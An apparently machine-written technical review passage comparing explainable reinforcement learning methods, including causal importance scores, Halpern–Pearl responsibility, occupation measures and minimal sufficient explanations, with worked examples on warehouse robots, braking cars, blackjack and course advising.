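Rain raises humidity, which can change the irrigation both directly and through its effect on crop weight. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,000 trajectories to learn the equations, then explained an irrigation decision of 0.67 on a dry day. Their method gave humidity a higher score than a saliency map did, which they attribute to the path through crop weight.

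The paper's equations suggest that the path through crop weight is very weak. On that day, an increase in humidity directly lowers irrigation at a rate of about 0.60 per unit. Through crop weight, it changes irrigation by at most about 0.03 per unit, for any previous irrigation between 0 and 1.5. Depending on the previous irrigation, this indirect effect can partly offset the direct one. An error of a few per cent in the learned equations would be as large as the effect the example is supposed to demonstrate.

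The result for rain is more convincing. The policy doesn't receive precipitation as an input, so a test that edits inputs can't change it. But in the simulated climate, each unit of precipitation adds 0.7 units of humidity, which lowers irrigation by about 0.42. A farmer who asks why the system used little water after a storm would reasonably expect the answer to mention rain.

### Two distances and one braking rule

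The collision-avoidance example shows most clearly how direct and total effects differ. A car starts from rest and must stop at the end of a track as quickly as possible. It observes its velocity, its distance from the start (X) and its distance to the end (D). The best policy is to accelerate fully until the car needs all the remaining distance to stop, then brake fully. The printed equation for this rule appears to have its inequality reversed. Under the equation as printed, the car would brake when the end was far away and accelerate when it was close, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' written description.

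The importance of both distances peaks at 0.502 around the point where the car switches to braking. A saliency map would give X zero importance throughout, because the rule uses only D. Wang and colleagues present their method's attribution of importance to X as an advantage, since a car's distance from the start determines how far it still has to go.

The two methods measure the results of different interventions, so they don't disagree. If an engineer edits the number that the policy receives for X and leaves D alone, the car's behaviour doesn't change, so the direct effect of X is zero. If the engineer instead moves the car forward, D shrinks as X grows, and near the switching point the car brakes earlier, so the total effect of X is not zero. An engineer should use the direct effect to decide which sensor needs a backup and the total effect to predict where on the track the car will brake.

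The total effect also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from X to D. But suppose the car calculates X by counting wheel turns and measures D with a rangefinder. The car's position causes both readings, and neither reading causes the other. A faulty wheel counter would change X without affecting the braking, so X would have no total effect either. The analyst can't tell from the log which graph is right, because D always equals the length of the track minus X.

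The height of the peak, 0.502, depends on δ rather than on how strongly the car responds to distance. The car either accelerates or brakes, so the action changes completely or not at all, and the score is that change divided by δ. When Wang and colleagues increased δ, the peak became lower and more steps had a non-zero score. A score of zero is also ambiguous. Velocity at the previous step scores zero throughout, even though it helps determine the car's position, probably because a small change in velocity moves the car too little in one step to change the decision.

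### Is a saliency map only an association?

Wang and colleagues call saliency maps "associational". Their formula for saliency conditions on a complete state in which one feature has a different value, whereas the formula for their own method uses an intervention.

For a policy that reads only the observed state, this distinction disappears. Once every input has a fixed value, no hidden cause of the inputs can also affect the action, so

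P(a | S = s′) = P(a | do(S = s′)) = π(a|s′).

An analyst who changes an input and runs the policy again is intervening on that input. The resulting score is a direct effect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods capture only direct effects. The term "associational" would fit a score computed from how often a feature and an action occur together in a log.

Wang and colleagues' method can depend more on the log than a saliency map does. In step 1, as described, the analyst learns the action's equation from trajectories along with the others, even though the policy is available. In the warehouse with the perfect sensor, obstacle and lamp always agree, so an equation learned from the log could attribute the action to either. Wang and colleagues must have used the actual braking rule in the collision example, because the linear regression they mention would give X the same score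 at every step. Analysts who have the policy should also use it directly and learn only the environment's equations from data.

### Scores when the action stays the same

In blackjack, the agent observes the total of its hand, whether it holds an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer's visible card, then draws a card or sticks. Wang and colleagues changed the total or the dealer's card by 1, or switched whether the agent held such an ace. In most steps, changing the total didn't alter the action, so the total scored zero even though a player needs it to decide whether to draw.

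They therefore also measure importance by the change in expected return:

wᵢ = |Q(new state, new action) − Q(s, a)| / δ.

These value-based scores were zero much less often. They were highest at the first step, which was closest to the point where the agent would change its decision. Joining several copies of the graph let the method score earlier steps too. The agent's past actions scored higher the closer they were to the decision being explained, while the scores for past hands and dealer's cards stayed about the same over time.

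But a feature can change the expected return without affecting the choice. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with two features, S₁ and S₂, an action a between −1 and 1, and the reward

R = 100 · S₂ + a · S₁.

The best action is 1 if S₁ is positive or zero and −1 if it is negative. S₂ doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount whatever the agent does. Yet when S₁ is well away from zero, the value-based score is 100 for S₂ and 1 for S₁. Wang and colleagues recommend using the action-based score by default and the value-based score as a supplement.

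Another solution is to measure how a feature changes the gap in value between two actions. Here the gap between a = 1 and a = −1 is 2 · S₁, so S₂ correctly receives no credit. If the agent chooses the action with the highest value, this measure also detects influences too small to change its choice.

### What the model has to assume

The main assumption is the graph. An analyst can't tell from the warehouse log whether narrowing an aisle reduces the obstacles in it, so the aisle's calculated total effect on braking depends on whether the analyst draws an arrow from the aisle to the obstacle. Wang and colleagues suggest getting the graph from background knowledge or causal discovery algorithms. These algorithms infer arrows from data, but they also need assumptions, such as linear equations with a particular kind of noise.

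Adding noise to a fitted value works poorly for on-or-off features. When the sensor fires in a narrow aisle with no obstacle, the lamp's noise term is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If the analyst then adds an obstacle, the lamp's value becomes 0.92 + 0.98 = 1.90, which is above the maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues point out that more flexible models could replace the additive noise, and that the method could average over several possible noise values.

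The accuracy of the environment's equations also depends on the trajectories they are learned from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an error in any equation biases the importance scores, and they expect difficulties with images, where a graph would need a very large number of variables. One advantage of a causal model is that letting a change spread to the variables it affects usually keeps the state realistic. In the warehouse with the perfect sensor, removing the obstacle also turns off the lamp, so the robot faces an ordinary empty aisle. But switching off the lamp alone still produces an impossible state, because the lamp doesn't affect the obstacle.

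The size of δ matters too, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores that use different sizes. Their appendices are inconsistent, giving δ as both 0.1 and 0.01 of a continuous feature's range, and both figures appear again in the 2023 journal version.

Their largest test suggests that the causal graph often makes little difference. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft observes eight features and fires its engines to land on a pad. The causal scores were similar to those of a saliency map except for the craft's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground. The other features of the current state affected the action only directly.

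### Causes that need a witness

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) build a causal model of how the agent arrives at an action. They take their definition of a cause from Halpern and Pearl, and it can handle actions with more than one sufficient cause.

One example is the robot that brakes for an obstacle or a red signal, where changing one input at a time finds no cause if both are present. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, a set of features X is a weak cause of an action if it meets three conditions:

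- X has its actual value and the agent takes the action.
- The analyst can find other features W, and values for them, such that changing X as well makes the agent act differently.
- If X keeps its actual value, the agent still takes the action when all or any part of W has the new values.

W is called the witness set, and it can be empty. For the obstacle, the witness is the signal. With the signal off, removing the obstacle stops the braking, and restoring it makes the robot brake again. The obstacle is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the signal. An actual cause is a weak cause that would stop being one if any of its features were dropped.

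The last condition rules out a candidate cause if changing W alone is enough to change the action. In the original warehouse, this means the lamp doesn't qualify as a cause of braking. The robot drives on when the lamp and obstacle are both off, but it also drives on when the obstacle is gone and the lamp is still on.

The responsibility of a cause is

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|),

where |W| is the number of features in the witness set. With the smallest possible witness sets, the obstacle and the red signal each have a responsibility of 1/2. If the robot braked only when both were present, neither would need a witness and each would have a responsibility of 1. Responsibilities therefore don't have to add up to 1, unlike shares of credit.

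In this model, the features of a state don't affect one another. If a robot brakes in response to the lamp, the obstacle therefore has no responsibility for the braking, even though it affects the braking through the lamp. Nashed and colleagues thus identify direct causes, while Wang and colleagues measure total effects, which include indirect ones. Both call their explanations causal, so a user has to check whether a tool reports direct causes or total effects.

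The framework can also treat rewards and transition probabilities as causes. A trained policy network has neither among its inputs, but a planner calculates its actions from them. In one example, a robot moves through a small grid with four goals and can break down unless it stops for repairs. When its designers accidentally reward repairs, the robot plans to repair itself repeatedly, and the reward at only one of the four goals still influences its next move. An explanation that lists this one reward could alert the designers to their mistake. The framework also explains moves by the robot's situation. When the robot was two steps from a breakdown, the framework attributed its move left to the time remaining (0.85), its location (0.68) and the ordinary type of square it was on (0.60).

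### Calculating responsibility

An exact search has to try every combination of possible causes, witnesses and values. Eight features with 20 values each give 25.6 billion states. For planners, Nashed and colleagues arrange the calculation in layers, one for each future step, and search backwards from the action. This search is exact if the number of steps is finite and the variables take discrete values. When planning has no final step, they cut off the graph after a fixed number of steps, which makes the result approximate.

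Their main algorithm, MeanRESP, averages responsibility over many possible witnesses and values. For the robot with an obstacle and a red signal, changing the obstacle alone has no effect. With the signal as witness, changing the obstacle has an effect for one of the signal's two values, and that case gets a credit of 1/2 because the witness contains one feature. The average is 0.25, or 0.125 after the optional division by the number of values the obstacle can take. These scores are suitable for ranking causes, but they aren't the responsibilities from the original definition.

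A faster version samples random combinations. It never reports a false cause under the chosen definition, because a positive score requires an actual example. It can miss real causes, but the chance of this falls quickly with more samples. If one sample in eight would reveal a cause, the chance of missing it after 50 samples is about 0.1 per cent. Neither version weights values by how often they occur, so an explanation doesn't change when the agent visits some states more often. The analyst must still decide which values count as possible, and some combinations may never occur in practice.

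Sampling also makes it easy to compare responsibility with Shapley values. Nashed and colleagues try to prove that a single feature's responsibility score cannot exceed its Shapley value, but the robot that sounds its horn when exactly one door is open is a counterexample. If all four combinations of doors are equally common and only the left door is open, the left door's Shapley value is 0.25 and its expected responsibility score is 0.31. Opening the right door would stop the horn, and closing the left one would then restart it. Such reversals lower the Shapley value but do not affect the responsibility score.

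Nashed and colleagues compared the scores in four environments, using 60 states from each. "Original" and "updated" are two versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and the updated one is the version described above. The table gives the average correlation between the scores:

| Comparison | Highway driving | Lunar Lander | Taxi | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and updated definitions | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
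| Original definition and Shapley | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Updated definition and Shapley | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

In Taxi and Lunar Lander, the original definition agreed more closely with Shapley values than with the updated definition. Different formal definitions of cause can therefore give different explanations, so a tool should specify which definition it uses. The comparison measures only agreement, so it can't show which scores are right.

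### Do people find causal explanations better?

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with simulated highway driving. In one, 189 people watched three clips of a car and ranked seven explanations of each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the new framework and three from older methods. Elizalde and colleagues (2009) look for features that change the expected return, Khan and colleagues (2009) report how often the agent expects to occupy states with extreme rewards, and N. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) report the likelihood of events.

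| Place | Information in the explanation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | Current features | New framework |
| 1 (tied) | Features of future states | New framework |
| 3 | Current features | Elizalde and colleagues |
| 4 (tied) | Rewards | New framework |
| 4 (tied) | Transition probabilities | New framework |
| 6 | Rewards | Khan and colleagues |
| 7 | Likelihood of events | N. Wang and colleagues |

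For each type of information, people preferred the new framework's explanation to the older one. The occupancy-based explanation came second to last. Nashed and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations from causal reasoning to those from heuristics. The differences between places in the ranking were highly significant. Each person supplied several rankings, which the significance test treats as independent, but this is unlikely to account for such large differences.

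The study is weaker evidence that causality itself made the explanations better. The explanation based on important future states tied for first place, but the framework finds those states by a heuristic search that ranks them by their contribution to the expected return, without applying the definition of cause. An older explanation based on current features also beat the causal ones based on rewards and transition probabilities, so the type of information mattered at least as much as the method.

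People may also have preferred the causal explanations because they were more complete. For one lane change, an older method gave only the car's current lane as the reason. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the other lane was empty. People could prefer the longer explanation without knowing whether the car's policy had used those facts.

In the other study, 199 people imagined being passengers or drivers who could take control. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether they needed the explanation. The two groups differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations about future states. Drivers were least likely to want control after an explanation based on current features and most likely after one based on rewards. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is an imperfect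 measure, and they leave tests of people's mental models to future work.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate an explainer without relying on people's preferences. Their survey includes experiments with new algorithms, among them ExplainableSCM, which bases its explanations on a structural causal model. They report that its explanations are 82 per cent more stable and that it predicts the environment's dynamics almost perfectly. Neither result establishes what drives an agent's actions. Dynamics describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, so a model can predict them perfectly without representing the policy. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because an explainer can give the same wrong reasons every time.

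## When is occupation frequency the right thing to report?

Occupation frequency is useful to report when someone wants to know what an action leads to. For example, a student whose advising program recommends two courses may want to know what would follow from taking them. Future visits show this directly, because they are an effect of the action. However, how often an agent visits a state is poor evidence of what triggered its action there.

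### Future visits as an effect

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then follows its usual policy. The expected discounted number of times that it takes action a′ in state s′ is

μ(s′, a′ | s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′ | s₀ = s, do(a₀ = a)).

This is an occupation measure that starts from the action in question and counts visits instead of shares. If the agent takes action b instead, the counts change, and the difference between the two sets of counts is the causal effect of choosing a over b. Multiplying by the rewards gives the difference in expected return:

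Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ [μ(s′, a′ | s, a) − μ(s′, a′ | s, b)] · r(s′, a′), summed over all pairs (s′, a′).

When the warehouse robot faces an obstacle, braking instead of driving on prevents one collision and adds one stop. A collision loses 100 points and a stop loses 1, so braking scores (−1)(−100) + (1)(−1) = 99 points more, provided the rest of the run is the same. An analyst with a simulator can measure this effect by forcing each action in turn. Estimating it from a log alone requires the recorded state to include everything that influences both the action and what follows.

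The same reasoning applies to a whole policy. Its expected return is

J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

where x is the discounted occupation measure. With the average form, the sum alone gives the average reward per step. The warehouse robot brakes in 19 per cent of its steps, so it averages −0.19 points. If it never braked and obstacles appeared just as often, it would average −19.

### What a change of policy is worth

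An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use advantages to calculate the gain from replacing a policy π with another policy π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σₛ x_π′(s) · Σₐ π′(a|s) · A_π(s, a).

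This is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits to Howard (1960). The gain is the sum over states of the new policy's occupation of each state times the old policy's advantage for the new policy's actions there.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof step by step. In a run of the new policy, the expected advantage at step t is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the old policy's value function. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over the steps cancels every V except the first, which leaves the new policy's expected return minus the old policy's.

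A two-state example shows how frequency and advantage combine. Suppose a badly trained robot drives too close to the wall in clear aisles, losing 0.01 points per step, and never brakes for obstacles. An obstacle is present in 1 per cent of steps, whatever the robot does.

| State | Share of steps | Correction | Advantage | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 0.99 | Keep to the middle | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
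| Obstacle ahead | 0.01 | Brake | 99 | 0.99 |

Although the clear aisle is 99 times as common, learning to brake is worth 100 times as much. This is why frequent decisions could be unimportant in the pruning experiments, which replaced an agent's decisions with default actions.

### Old visits and new visits

The lemma requires the new policy's visits, but a log contains those of the old policy. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a long route, which earns nothing, or a short cut through a crossing. At the crossing it earns 10 points if it drives carefully and loses 10 if it doesn't. The current policy takes the short cut in 1 per cent of runs and always drives carelessly there, so its expected return is −0.1. A new policy that always takes the short cut and drives carefully would earn 10, a gain of 10.1.

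Under the current policy, taking the short cut has an advantage of −10 − (−0.1) = −9.9, and driving carefully at the crossing has an advantage of 10 − (−10) = 20. Without discounting, each advantage is weighted by the expected number of visits. The new policy visits both places once per run, so the lemma correctly gives an improvement of −9.9 + 20 = 10.1. The old policy visits the crossing only 0.01 times per run on average, so using its visits gives −9.9 + 0.2 = −9.7, which makes a large improvement look like a large loss.

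*Muesli* (2021), which presents a training algorithm, splits the gain into the figure based on old visits and a correction for the change in visits, which here is 0.99 · 20 = 19.8. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives another exact version, which keeps the old visits but uses the new policy's Q-values. It gives 9.9 for the junction and 0.2 for the crossing, again 10.1 in total. We can take the visits for this calculation from the old log, but we still have to estimate the new policy's returns.

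Kakade and Langford describe the same difficulty in training, using the example of an agent that initially spends 80 per cent of its time in one state and 20 per cent in another. As the agent improves its choices in the common state, the share of time it spends in the other state falls as low as one in ten million. The agent almost stops learning in that state, and its average reward stays nearly flat for a long time.

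### The fewest facts that prove an action best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, turn occupation times reward into sentences. They assume that a planner knows the transition probabilities and rewards and has calculated the best policy. Their method then works as follows:

1. Group the states by reward, so that each group i has a single reward rᵢ.
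2. Calculate λᵢ, the expected discounted number of visits to each group after the recommended action.
3. Calculate what mentioning the group adds to the argument, λᵢ · (rᵢ − r_min), where r_min is the lowest possible reward.
4. Add groups to the explanation, largest contribution first, until its value exceeds the expected return of every other action.
5. Insert each chosen group into a sentence template.

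The value of an explanation E is

V_E = Σ λᵢrᵢ over the groups in E + Σ λⱼr_min over the groups left out.

The explanation is sufficient if the recommended action is still the best when every omitted group is assigned its lowest possible reward. It is minimal if no smaller set of groups would be sufficient. If the reward has several parts, each part has its own groups and its own lowest possible reward.

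Khan and colleagues use three templates to describe how often an action leads to a situation. In the first, they state that the action leads to the situation about λ times, which is higher or lower than for any other action. They use this template when the gap is large, which for a high frequency means at least twice the next highest. In the second, they state that the frequency is as high or as low as for any other action, and in the third, they state only the frequency.

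Khan and colleagues' main example is a program that advises computer science students at the University of Waterloo. In each of three terms, it recommends two of seven electives. The student has to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. The model has 117.4 million states, and Khan and colleagues estimated its transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 students. According to one explanation, taking CS343 and CS448 is best because it is likely to lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as for any other action.

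One sentence can be enough to explain a recommendation, as an example with invented rewards shows. Suppose passing six courses is worth 100 points and covering three areas is worth 50, with no points for a missed goal. The recommended pair gives a 0.86 chance of the first and a 0.95 chance of the second, for an expected total of 133.5. If the next best pair has chances of 0.60 and 0.40, its expected total is 80. The recommended pair's chance of passing six courses is worth 86 by itself, which is already more than 80, so the explanation needs only that fact. If the next best pair instead has chances of 0.80 and 0.90, its expected total is 125, which is more than 86, so the explanation needs both facts.

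Khan and colleagues found that most explanations were short. In the course problem, one fact was enough for 134 starting states and two were enough for the other 48. The second-best action had, on average, 46 per cent of the best action's value in the one-fact cases and 81 per cent in the two-fact cases, so explanations needed more facts when the two actions were closer in value. In a model that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, no explanation needed more than six of the 19 possible facts.

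A reader can't check the proof from the sentence alone, because it omits the value of the next best action. Some students noticed a gap of this kind when Khan and colleagues tested the explanations on 37 of them. Each student rated three computed explanations, giving 111 responses:

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the explanation without other information | 65 of 111 | 59% |
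| Believed it was accurate | 84 of 111 | 76% |
| Gained information that helped them decide | 79 of 111 | 71% |
| Wanted information beyond the explanation | 77 of 111 | 69% |
| Initially disagreed with the recommendation | 26 of 111 | 23% |
| Changed their minds after the explanation | 9 of 26 | 35% |

Most of the students who needed more information to understand the explanation wanted to see the frequencies for other actions or to know how the researchers had estimated the probabilities. The students also saw two explanations by human advisors. When asked what was most convincing, 57 per cent chose the two kinds of explanation together, 32 per cent the advisors' explanations alone, and 11 per cent the computed explanations alone.

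These results show that students found the explanations useful, but not that they made better choices. Only nine students changed their minds, and a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation could have had the same effect. In Nashed and colleagues' driving study, people ranked this method near the bottom.

### Comparing two futures

Many of the students wanted to ask why one action was better than another. Khan and colleagues extended their system to show the same frequencies for the student's preferred action. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) starts from such questions. In its example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up.

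The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions in the user's question. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the new policy follows the user's route at first and then returns to the agent's policy. A simulator runs both policies, and classifiers translate the states into concepts such as "next to the monster". The explanation lists the consequences that occur on the agent's route but not on the user's, or those that occur on either route but not the other.

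In a pilot survey, 82 participants tended to prefer explanations that covered a whole strategy and gave plenty of information over explanations of a single action. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the example was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious. The preference may therefore not hold for harder tasks.

If the environment is random, their method can follow the most likely path, which can be misleading. Suppose each of ten moves has a 10 per cent chance of a delay. The most likely path contains no delay, but 65 per cent of runs contain at least one. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, avoid this by estimating the probability of each event at each future step, which also keeps the timing that an occupation measure discards. Adding up an event's discounted probabilities gives its future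 occupation, and multiplying each event's occupation by its reward and summing the results gives the Q-value.

They tested it on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. From one position with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps. At the same position with 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from step 18 onwards. The estimates were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. But for actions the policy had not chosen, the largest error in an estimated probability ranged from 0.21 to 0.78, depending on the event, so a comparison with one of those actions could be badly wrong in a particular state.

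In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) record expected future visits while the agent learns its Q-values. Each time the algorithm updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a table of expected visits, which they call a belief map. They prove that, for lookup tables that start at zero, the map times the rewards always equals the Q-value, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

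A Q-value alone can't supply this information. If two routes are each worth 2 points, their Q-values don't show which one the agent will take. A simulation can show the route, but the simulated experience may differ from the experience the Q-value was learned from. One of their blackjack agents learned from a small, fixed set of recorded play and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map overstated how often another card would take it over 21, and a simulation of the real game would not show that error.

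Explaining an action by its expected outcomes is still uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 31 works that do this, fewer than for any other way of explaining an action. A recent example, *TalkToAgent* (2025), uses language models to explain agents. It adapts van der Waa and colleagues' simulation to show when an action's rewards should arrive, and treats this as a separate task from finding the features that influenced the action.

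### A good action for an unrelated reason

The two tasks need to stay separate because an agent can take a good action for a reason unrelated to what makes it good. In the warehouse with the perfect sensor, one robot brakes for obstacles and the other for the lamp. For both, braking results in one fewer collision and one more stop. An explanation by consequences is therefore the same, and true, for both robots, but you can't tell from it whether the obstacle or the lamp triggered the braking.

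Lee's 2022 dissertation reports that earlier work distinguishes justifications from explanations. A justification shows that a model makes good choices but can't explain its individual decisions. By that standard, Khan and colleagues produce justifications. For a planner, a justification comes close to an explanation, since the planner chooses the action with the highest expected return. But it doesn't identify which feature of the current state led to that choice. A student who learns that two courses lead to graduation 0.86 times doesn't learn which past grade led the program to recommend them.

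A trained network may choose actions without calculating their consequences, and it may choose badly. A sufficient explanation exists only for an optimal action, so the method cannot explain why an agent made a mistake. Comparing futures can show how much worse the mistake made the outcome, but finding what triggered it requires changing the inputs. Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi comparison does both. The probabilities of events describe the strategy, and changing the fuel from 10 to 9 units shows that the strategy depends on fuel.

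Predicted consequences are also only as reliable as the model that produces them. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, acknowledge that they can't justify the transition probabilities or the rewards, only the choice of action given both. The students in the Waterloo records presumably had some choice of electives. If the more motivated ones favoured certain courses, the model would overstate how much those courses help everyone else, and the figure of 0.86 would partly reflect who took them.

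### Averages and safety reviews

Visit frequencies also have a legitimate use after a causal test. Suppose an analyst has changed a feature in every state and recorded e(s) = 1 where the action changed and e(s) = 0 elsewhere. If x(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, the sum Σ x(s) · e(s) is the share of time in which its action depends on that feature. For a robot that brakes for obstacles only in narrow aisles, the obstacle's score is 0.74, because the robot spends 74 per cent of its time in those aisles. The lamp's score is 0 however often it is on, because changing it did not change the action in any state.

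An average of a feature's effects, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is meaningful if the agent will keep meeting states in the same proportions. If the effects can be positive or negative, the analyst should average their absolute values so that they don't cancel, as they do in averaged Shapley values. If the question is about decisions to stop, each stop should count once, however long it lasts.

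Occupation is also the right weight for the average cost of small, random faults. Kakade and Langford show that if an agent follows a different policy with a small probability α at each step, its return changes by α times the figure based on old visits, plus an error of order α². At the junction, with α = 0.01, this predicts a loss of 0.097 points, and the true loss is 0.095. For the warehouse robot, suppose a fault reverses the obstacle reading once in 1,000 steps. The average loss per step is

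0.001 · (0.81 · 1 + 0.19 · 99) ≈ 0.02 points,

where 1 is the cost of a needless stop and 99 the extra cost of a collision.

In a safety review, the average loss can be small even when a rare failure is serious. Suppose the robot follows the lamp, and the sensor misses an obstacle once in a million steps. The average loss is about 0.0001 points per step, roughly 200 times smaller than the loss from the random fault. But the robot drives into every obstacle that the sensor misses. A log may not contain such a case, and even 1,000 independent steps without one are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

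Lee's method for finding important decisions has the same limitation. It splits the agent's visits into those before and those after the agent reaches a given state, then calculates how much the return from the start would change if the agent switched to another policy there. The result depends on the chance of reaching the state, so a disastrous decision in a very rare state can score low.

Kakade and Langford argue that training needs a performance measure that doesn't give unlikely states less weight. They propose starting the agent from a more even distribution of states and prove a bound that shows why this helps:

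J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (ε/(1 − γ)) · maxₛ [x_π*(s)/x_π(s)].

Here π* is an optimal policy, and ε is an upper limit on the average advantage still available under the current policy's visits. If the optimal agent spends 20 per cent of its steps in a state and the current agent spends only one in 100,000 there, the ratio is 20,000, and a small ε guarantees very little. Starting the current agent in that state more often raises the state's share of visits and lowers the ratio.

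The same argument applies to safety reviews. A reviewer can start the robot in each dangerous state, including states missing from the log, and change its inputs there one at a time. The reviewer should weight the results by the harm that a wrong action would do, or report the worst case.
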